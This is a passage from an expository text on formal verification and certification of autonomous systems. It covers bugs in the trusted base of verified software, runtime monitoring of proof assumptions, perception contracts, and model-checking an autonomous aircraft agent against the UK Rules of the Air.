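The radar at Thule detected a real echo, but the system misidentified it. Neither better radar nor a check of the decision rule would have helped. The people at the conference avoided disaster by using information the system lacked, such as Khrushchev's location.

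A belief can also go out of date. If a car closes on the one in front at 10 metres per second and the percept "safe" arrives half a second late, the gap is already 5 metres shorter than the sensors measured.

### Bugs around verified programs

Every proof relies on a trusted computing base, meaning everything that has to work for the result to hold. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides this base into formal models of components such as the processor, unmodeled components such as the operating system, and the tools that check the proof.

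Fonseca and colleagues investigated how often this base fails. They studied IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems that spread data or commands across several servers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, deliberately disrupting the network and file system, and looking for bugs known from similar unverified programs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and users | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
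| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the program to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool reported any program as verified if the prover crashed |
| The protocols that the teams had verified | 0 | |

The bug in IronFleet's tool is particularly alarming because another bug triggered it. The developers had packaged the prover with incompatible libraries, so it crashed at startup, and the tool did not detect the error message. The tool would have passed a program containing the assertion "false". An engineer can catch such a failure by occasionally running the verifier on a program it should reject.

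One bug involved a function that Verdi's developers had verified. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping the first one catch up. The proof did not cover memory use.

The team spent more than eight months on the study, searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none. This is impressive because such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, the researchers counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are much larger and have far more users. In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) adds that a fair comparison would be with systems that developers had checked by other methods for the same cost. The researchers did not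 make that comparison, so their study can't show that proof is the best use of a limited budget.

A proof does show where to test. The faulty connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically amounted to a few hundred lines, and the team's testing toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. In a robot with a verified decision procedure, the equivalent places to test are the code that turns sensor readings into percepts and the code that passes the chosen actions to the motors.

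### The compiler that held up

Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, provide stronger evidence for verification. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. If one version printed a different answer from the others, its compiler was probably wrong.

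"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project that reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on at least one valid program and compiled another incorrectly without warning.

One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in its front end, which the proof did not cover. One of them made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two further bugs came from the model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, caught the oversized numbers.

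CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the team had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and had found no wrong-code errors in its development version. It never found any in the optimising stages, where GCC had most of its bugs. This is unusually direct evidence that proof removes errors that ordinary development leaves in, even when experts write the software.

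Later bugs fit the same pattern. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions a rarely used instruction that CompCert printed incorrectly, and two whose descriptions in the processor model omitted the fact that they overwrite certain stored values. The model was wrong in places even though engineers had documented the processor in detail, so a model of city traffic is likely to be much less accurate.

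The proof checker could also be faulty. CompCert's proof relies on Coq (now called Rocq), in which about one critical bug has been found each year. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) nevertheless think it highly unlikely that such a bug has hidden an error in CompCert. CompCert's developers would have had to trigger the bug by accident, and the translation error it hid would have had to be rare enough for testing to miss.

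Users can reduce the remaining risk by staying within what the proof covers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear safety system that uses CompCert and strictly avoids its unproven extensions.

### What "verified" explains

By itself, the word "verified" explains very little about a decision, because it doesn't identify the property that was proved. The parked cruise control would also count as verified. Knowing the property helps an investigator eliminate causes. If AJPF has proved that a car accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and the car accelerated into a lorry, the investigator can start by examining that belief.

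A counterexample explains much more than a proof does, because it lists the percepts, beliefs and actions that led to a bad choice. An engineer can replay it on the actual program without trusting the verifier. But it may be a false alarm caused by an over-approximation, and it shows only one way to fail.

A proof certificate records the steps of a proof so that a small, separate program can check them. In Coq, for example, tools may build a proof by any method because a small kernel checks the result. A certificate would also have exposed IronFleet's faulty tool, since a prover that has crashed can't produce one. A certificate gives people a reason to trust the verdict, but someone who read thousands of its steps would rarely learn why the system made its decisions.

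The most informative part of a proof may be its invariant. An invariant such as "the car can always still stop in time" explains why the corrected controller is safe, and an engineer can discuss it with someone who has never seen the proof, whereas "the car has not passed the obstacle" only repeats the requirement. Coverage results show which parts of the program the proved properties depend on. An assessor who asked for the property, the assumptions, the invariant and the coverage results would learn far more than one who accepted the verdict alone.

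### Stating and monitoring the assumptions

Defenders of formal verification have long accepted that proofs rest on assumptions. One way to address this is to state the assumptions openly in the properties being proved, as Dennis and colleagues do. Trying to find a proof can also reveal which assumptions a system needs. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) used this process to identify what a safety controller needs from the rest of the car. The resulting guarantee holds even if a neural network does the ordinary driving.

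A list of assumptions can't include the ones nobody noticed. Smith illustrates this with a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer can specify the temperature, price and volume, but will still forget to require that the refrigerator not fling objects across the room when its door opens. People fill such gaps with common sense, which a model checker lacks.

Engineers can also monitor the proof's assumptions while the system runs and switch to a safe fallback when one fails. This lets them detect some risks that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, if the proof assumes that a car can brake at 3 metres per second squared, the car can measure its braking and slow down when a slippery road reduces it below that value.

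Selvaraj and colleagues point out that monitoring would not have made up for the faults in their models. When the obstacle fails to move out of the way, the monitor detects the broken assumption, but by then the car has 0.1 metres left. In the model where the safety controller has nothing to do, a monitor could trigger the brakes needlessly, perhaps every time the car tried to pull away. A monitor also relies only on sensor data, so it can miss an obstacle for the same reason the car does.

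The monitor is software too. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool that verifies the C code of monitors but still relies on an unverified compiler, Clang. The developers consider the risk from the compiler small because Clang is well tested and the monitors use only simple parts of C.

Combining methods helps because each one misses different things. *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for ground robots in which a design has to pass mathematical proofs and statistical tests in simulation, and then run with monitors that watch for violations. The proofs, tests and monitors all take their requirements from the same central model, so all three could miss a hazard that the model leaves out.

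### Putting a limit on perception error

A perception contract addresses the gap between sensors and beliefs by stating a limit on how wrong the sensing may be, which engineers can use as an assumption in the proof. Suppose the contract for the braking car is that the measured distance is always within 0.2 metres of the true one. The corrected controller in the earlier example needed 1.67 metres, so it should now accept the request only if the measured distance is at least 1.87 metres. The true distance is then at least 1.67 metres, and the proof applies to the real obstacle as long as the contract holds and the other assumptions are right.

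Someone still has to show that the contract holds, usually by testing. If a car measures distance ten times a second, 3 million independent measurements without a violation still leave room, by the 3/n bound, for one about every 28 hours. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so 3 million frames amount to far fewer independent tests.

Engineers can instead derive the limit from data. The demonstrations by Baras and colleagues include perception based on conformal prediction, which calculates an error margin from past errors. If engineers have 99 past errors and use the 90th smallest as the margin, the next error has at least a 90% chance of staying within it, provided it comes from the same conditions as the others. That probability is an average over all situations, so the margin might almost always hold in daylight but often fail at night.

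Neither approach helps much when the car fails to detect an obstacle, because there is then no measured distance to correct. Engineers would need a separate contract for detection, such as a limit on how often the car overlooks a pedestrian within 30 metres. They would also have to decide which pedestrians to include in the tests, and the result might not hold for someone in a costume or behind a pushchair.

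## What proofs about decisions contribute to certification

Engineers who have proved something about a system's decisions and limited its perception errors still have to convince others that the system is safe to use. For an aircraft, they have to convince a regulator such as the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. In a process called certification, the manufacturer submits evidence that a new type of aircraft meets the safety regulations, and the regulator issues a type certificate if it accepts the evidence.

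### Certifying the pilot's decisions

A type certificate covers the aircraft but not the pilot, who needs a separate licence. The manufacturer can therefore assume that the crew is qualified and, as *Verifying autonomous systems* puts it, benevolent.

The assumption is reasonable for people. Pilots have trained for years, examiners have watched them fly, and most of them are aboard the aircraft, so a crash would endanger them as well. None of this applies to a program, so if a program makes the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer has to supply evidence about those decisions too.

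Regulators were slow to specify what that evidence should be. UK policy required unmanned aircraft to meet at least the same standards as manned ones, but nobody had laid down how to show this for an autonomous pilot, as Webster, Fisher and colleagues noted in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). Webster, Cameron and colleagues reported in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014) that the UK had guidelines but still no full regulations. The guidelines required an unmanned aircraft to be at least as safe as a manned one and to behave equivalently. The International Civil Aviation Organization considered a remote pilot essential for any flight near other civil aircraft, which largely preserved the old assumption because a person could still take over.

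Around 2020, Costello and Xu wrote in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* that there was still no clear path for certifying a vehicle to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots.

### The comparison with a driving test

In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck suggests treating a driving program somewhat like a learner driver. Engineers would write the skills assessed in the driving test as formal requirements and prove that the program never chooses to break them. A runtime monitor would then check the same requirements on the road, and an authority could revoke the car's "licence" if the car stopped meeting them.

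In a human driving test, the examiner might see the learner handle only two roundabouts and one pedestrian crossing. This is usually enough because people generalise in familiar ways, so a learner who can merge into a short gap will rarely crash when given a longer one. The Apollo driving system did crash when given a longer gap. A program that passed the same test would therefore deserve less trust than the learner, but a proof about every combination of percepts could justify some of the trust that the test does not.

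In other respects, a proof covers less than a driving test. The examiner sees the learner's eyesight, steering and judgement working together, and can fail the learner for a dangerous act that is not on any list. A proof covers only the rules that have been written down and, as Luckcuck points out, assumes that the sensors are correct.

A bad learner driver endangers the people around one car, but a fault in a program can affect thousands of cars at once. A proof about the program also applies to every car that runs the same version under the same assumptions.

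### Three Rules of the Air

The 2011 study tested this idea on the UK's Rules of the Air, which pilots have to follow. The rules run to about 15,000 words, and some depend on vague notions such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. Webster and colleagues chose three fairly clear ones:

- when two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right;
- an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise;
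- an aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission.

They wrote a rational agent with 44 plans to fly a simple unmanned aircraft, after consulting researchers at the defence company BAE Systems about typical designs. The three rules became

G (B approaching → B turning_right)

G ((B changing_heading ∧ B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise) → ¬B turning_right)

G (B taxiing → B has_clearance)

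AJPF proved all three. The team also used SPIN to check a simpler version of the aircraft's program, which had no explicit beliefs or goals.

The team also deliberately introduced a typical programming error. Normally, if the agent has to avoid another aircraft and correct its course at the same time, it avoids the aircraft first. The team removed that priority, and the agent began to turn right to avoid the other aircraft and then turned left to correct its course. AJPF found the error when it checked the first formula.

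Each formula simplifies the rule it stands for. "Told otherwise", for example, covers a controller's instructions, signals on the ground and the pattern of traffic. A regulator would also have to read the formulas carefully, because a single character can reverse a rule. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer version of the study by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, prints the third formula with an extra "not", which is almost certainly a misprint. As printed, the formula requires that an agent that believes it is taxiing must not believe it has clearance.

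### When the rules conflict

The first two rules can conflict. Suppose an aircraft near an aerodrome is changing its heading, nobody has told it to turn right, and it meets another aircraft head-on. The first rule requires a right turn and the second forbids one, but a sensible pilot would avoid the collision.

In the version for SPIN, the team wrote this priority into the second formula, which applies only when nothing is approaching. The second formula for the rational agent has no such exception, yet AJPF proved it along with the first. Both can hold only if the agent never has this combination of beliefs, so the program must resolve the conflict when it updates its beliefs. An assessor who read only the agent's formulas would not learn which rule takes priority, but the agent's plans show it, because the plan for handling both events at once is to avoid the other aircraft.

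A pilot should sometimes break the head-on rule. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would take both aircraft to the same side. The team added plans for this case and replaced the first formula with three, all of which AJPF proved. These formulas require the agent to turn left if it believes the other aircraft intends to turn left, and to turn right if it believes the other intends to turn right or if it doesn't know what the other intends.

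Webster and colleagues see no real conflict with the rules here, since human pilots also interpret them, a skill known as airmanship. But a regulator can leave this judgement to a licensed pilot, while it would have to approve the program's exception explicitly. This is more work for the regulator, but it lets people debate the exception before an accident instead of afterwards.

### A perfect rule with an imperfect sensor

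The three proofs do not cover how often the sensor misses an approaching aircraft. In the longer version, Webster and colleagues modelled a sensor that detects 95% of them, and used PRISM to calculate that the aircraft would obey the head-on rule throughout the run in only 87% of cases.

The result is below 95%, probably because one run can include several encounters. The chance of detecting every aircraft is 0.95² ≈ 90% for two encounters and 0.95³ ≈ 86% for three. Even though its program always reacts correctly to what the sensor reports, the autonomous aircraft would therefore break the rule in more than one run in eight, which is far too often for an aviation regulator to accept.

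Fisher would treat even the 87% with caution. In a 2021 talk, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, he said that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much. He therefore considers evidence from them weak. Regulators can hardly do without such estimates, but they can ask how the engineers estimated each number and how the result would change if that number were wrong.

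### The model that turned too quickly

By 2014, the team had extended its work to 23 properties. Some came from interviews with aviation experts, including requirements that the agent check its fuel before taxiing and plan a new route when it learns that airspace has closed.

The new agent divided the work differently. When it believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it switches to an "emergency avoid" mode, and a separate planner works out the turn to the right. The formula for the head-on rule now requires only that the agent eventually makes this switch:

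G (B intruder → F B emergency_avoid)

The proof no longer covers the direction of the turn, so a regulator would need separate evidence about the planner.

Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and the team applied it to other aircraft. A yes/no percept can't show whether an aircraft obeys this rule, because that depends on speeds and turning rates. The researchers therefore gave AJPF a simple physical model of two aircraft flying towards each other, and compared the model with a detailed flight simulator.

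The aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but only 820 feet apart in the simulator. Turns were instant in the model, but in the simulator the aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so a 10.6-degree turn took about 13 seconds. When Webster and colleagues added this turning rate to the model, the distance fell to 929 feet. They suspect that part of the remaining 109-foot difference comes from the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they did not model.

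Both versions of the model made the manoeuvre look safer than it was in the simulator. The AJPF proof alone would not have revealed this, because it assumed the model's physics was correct.

AJPF then confirmed that the aircraft kept at least 500 feet apart in the corrected model for about 1,000 sensor ranges, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet. At the longest range, the aircraft had 429 feet to spare, much more than the remaining error. A regulator should want the same comparison at the shortest range, where the aircraft starts to turn latest. The check also covered only one encounter, with a single aircraft that came from straight ahead and did not react.

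Adding physical detail to a model can make checking the agent's decisions less complete. If the agent receives only a yes/no percept, AJPF tries both values. If the percept depends on the positions of simulated aircraft, some values may never occur, so AJPF never checks how the agent responds to them. The team therefore recommends using several models with different amounts of detail.

### The fuel reading that stayed in memory

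The simulator exposed an error in the model, but AJPF found an error in the agent that the simulator had missed. The agent requests its fuel level three times during a mission: before it taxis out, before it approaches its destination, and before it taxis in. It should delete each reading after using it, but the programmers had written only two of the three deletions.

The agent could therefore believe in two fuel levels at once, and might approve a route that needed more fuel than it had. This never caused trouble in the simulated flights because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. AJPF found the error in less than six minutes, by checking that the agent eventually deletes every belief about fuel:

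G (B fuel_level → F ¬B fuel_level)

Here "fuel_level" stands for one particular reading. The team added the missing deletion and ran the check again, which took just under two hours and found no errors.

A regulator who looked only at performance would probably have seen a perfect record. Simulated flights would have revealed the error only if a tester had given the aircraft too little fuel at the moment when the old reading mattered.

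When software changes, engineers can rerun many proofs overnight, while an operator can't easily repeat millions of miles of driving after each update. The engineers still have to check that the properties and assumptions suit the new version.

### Handing over a table leg

Farrell and colleagues describe another project, in which BERT 2, a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, helps a person assemble a table. Before the robot hands over a table leg, the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure all have to be right. The researchers examined the handover with formal verification, simulation and experiments on the real robot, and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements of the others.

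Fisher explains in a talk that engineers make such a comparison by expressing the same requirement in three forms: a logical formula for a mathematical model, an assertion that a simulator can check, and a scenario for people to try with the prototype. Formal verification is largely automatic, simulation is partly automatic, and the physical tests are manual.

Suppose a proof shows that the robot never lets go unless all three conditions are met, but in the laboratory it drops a leg. The pressure sensor may be faulty, the model may omit a delay between the reading and the release, or the requirement may set the necessary pressure too low. The disagreement shows that there is a mistake but not where it is. Checking the sensor, the delay and the pressure limit would then show the engineers whether to change the robot, the model or the requirement.

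Even a crude simulation can be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which researchers could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a low-fidelity simulation. But the study started from bugs already seen in the field, so engineers using only the simulator might have found fewer of them.

Fisher says that engineers can be certain about the verified decisions, but that practical tests of the whole system often give users and regulators more confidence. Regulators have some reason for this preference, since only practical tests include the real sensors and motors. But practical tests are the least likely of the three methods to expose a rare fault in the decisions.

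Farrell and colleagues regard combining such evidence as an open problem. Engineers have no agreed way to turn a proof, a simulation and a set of experiments into one overall level of confidence. The three may not even concern the same property. For example, a proof that the agent reacts to every alert does not show that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others.

### What official standards accept

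Aviation has had a standard for formal methods since 2012. Luckcuck and Farrell describe this standard, DO-333 (ED-216 in Europe), which supplements the airborne software standard DO-178C. Regulators can therefore consider a proof without first inventing a new category of evidence.

Manufacturers already use formal tools for conventional aircraft software. *Automating Avionics Certification activities using Formal Methods* reports that the most critical software must meet 69 objectives, 42 of which concern verification and validation. Engineers usually do most of this work by hand. Collins Aerospace used model checking to automate some of the peer review and test case creation for software that included flight controls and crew alerts.

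However, a standard for checking software against requirements doesn't determine what an autonomous pilot should be required to do. A manufacturer could prove that its agent always turns right to avoid a collision, but someone would still have to decide which other rules the agent needs before it can replace a pilot. The Rules of the Air contain only some of these, and the team had to get others from interviews because human pilots learn them through training and experience.

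Fisher's broader criticism is that current certification often assumes engineers can list all the hazards beforehand and prepare a response to each, and that the list will not change during the system's life. He argues that this does not work for critical systems in uncertain environments, where assessors need to verify how and why the system decides. Assessors would still need a list of hazards to choose which properties to verify, but a proof can cover combinations of events that nobody listed.

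The nuclear industry has less experience with such evidence. In 2021, Luckcuck and Farrell wrote that discussions with its regulators were only beginning. As a starting point, academics and the UK's civil nuclear regulator had just published a white paper on autonomous systems in hazardous environments.

Nuclear practice favours designs that are easier to verify. Farrell and colleagues explain that a robot's safety system has to be physically separate from its control system and independent of it. The inspection robot's small stop rule fits this approach, because engineers can verify it without verifying the route planner.

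### How far practice has come by 2026

In their June 2026 report, which grew out of a workshop two years earlier, Farrell and colleagues mention ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEEE 7009 for fail-safe design as initial guidance. But they consider existing standards poorly suited to systems that learn, adapt and work in open environments.

Most of the systems discussed work reliably only under restricted conditions, which engineers call an operational design domain. A factory robot, for example, may be safe behind a fence but not in a street. DAISY, the system for hospital emergency departments, uses input from real clinicians but has not yet been evaluated with real patients. The open problem for the nuclear inspection robot is still how to show that its autonomy is safe enough.

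A domestic robot at the University of Hertfordshire lets its owners create new behaviours by combining existing actions, so its rules may change after it has been approved. The researchers model-checked the robot's decisions and also provided support for verifying the behaviours that users enter. A certificate for such a robot would have to cover the process for verifying new behaviours as well as the original rules.

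The report's roadmap puts templates for evidence within the next ten years, reusable safety arguments 10 to 20 years away, and broad regulatory acceptance more than 20 years away. Some of the technical work may go much faster, since two researchers with a coding agent built one of the best neural-network verifiers in two months. Even with better tools, regulators would still have to decide which requirements to adopt.

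Autonomous systems are being deployed before this roadmap is complete. Waymo's service no longer seems to fit Farrell and colleagues' description of autonomous driving in cities as still relatively controlled experiments. If broad acceptance of the new methods takes another 20 years, many systems will enter service with much better evidence about their performance than about how they decide.

### What an assessor can check without the code

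Webster and colleagues wrote their own agents, so they could inspect every plan. In 2011, they named the code of an aircraft already in operation as a possible next step. An outside assessor may have much less material to inspect, which could limit what the assessor can establish.

| What the assessor has | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The running system | How often it fails in sampled scenarios, and some of the factors that affect its decisions | Whether a rare fault exists, and which beliefs led to a decision |
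| Records of a rational agent's percepts, beliefs and actions | Why it made the recorded decisions | What it would decide in other situations |
| A model supplied by the manufacturer | What every decision in the model would be | Whether the code matches the model |
| The code of the decision procedure | Whether it satisfies a property in every case covered by the assumptions, if the check is feasible | Whether the assumptions are true and the vehicle runs this code |

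Records help most after an accident. Luckcuck describes a proposed "ethical black box", which would store a system's sensor input and internal state so investigators could examine its decisions later. If the aircraft with the fuel error had run short of fuel, its records could have shown two fuel readings in memory, but only after the flight. A check of the code found the error beforehand.

A manufacturer might prefer to supply a model instead of the code. Webster and colleagues warn that a model written for an existing program may be inaccurate, and verifying an inaccurate model won't produce useful evidence. One remedy is to write and verify the specification first, then develop the code from it by a formal method. Another is to run the verified agent program itself, which AJPF makes possible.

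Manufacturers have good reasons not to publish their code. Competitors could copy it, and an attacker could search it for the one input in four billion that triggers a dangerous choice. But a regulator can inspect the code in confidence. The regulator could also write the properties itself and watch the manufacturer run the checks. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the vehicles run the version that was checked, for example by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short value calculated from the code that in practice changes whenever the code does.

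Reading an autonomous system's code may not reveal why the system makes its decisions, especially if the decision procedure is a neural network. A regulator that wants evidence about those reasons therefore has to ask for it before the manufacturer designs the system. By the time the system is ready for certification, it may be too late to replace an opaque decision procedure with a readable one.
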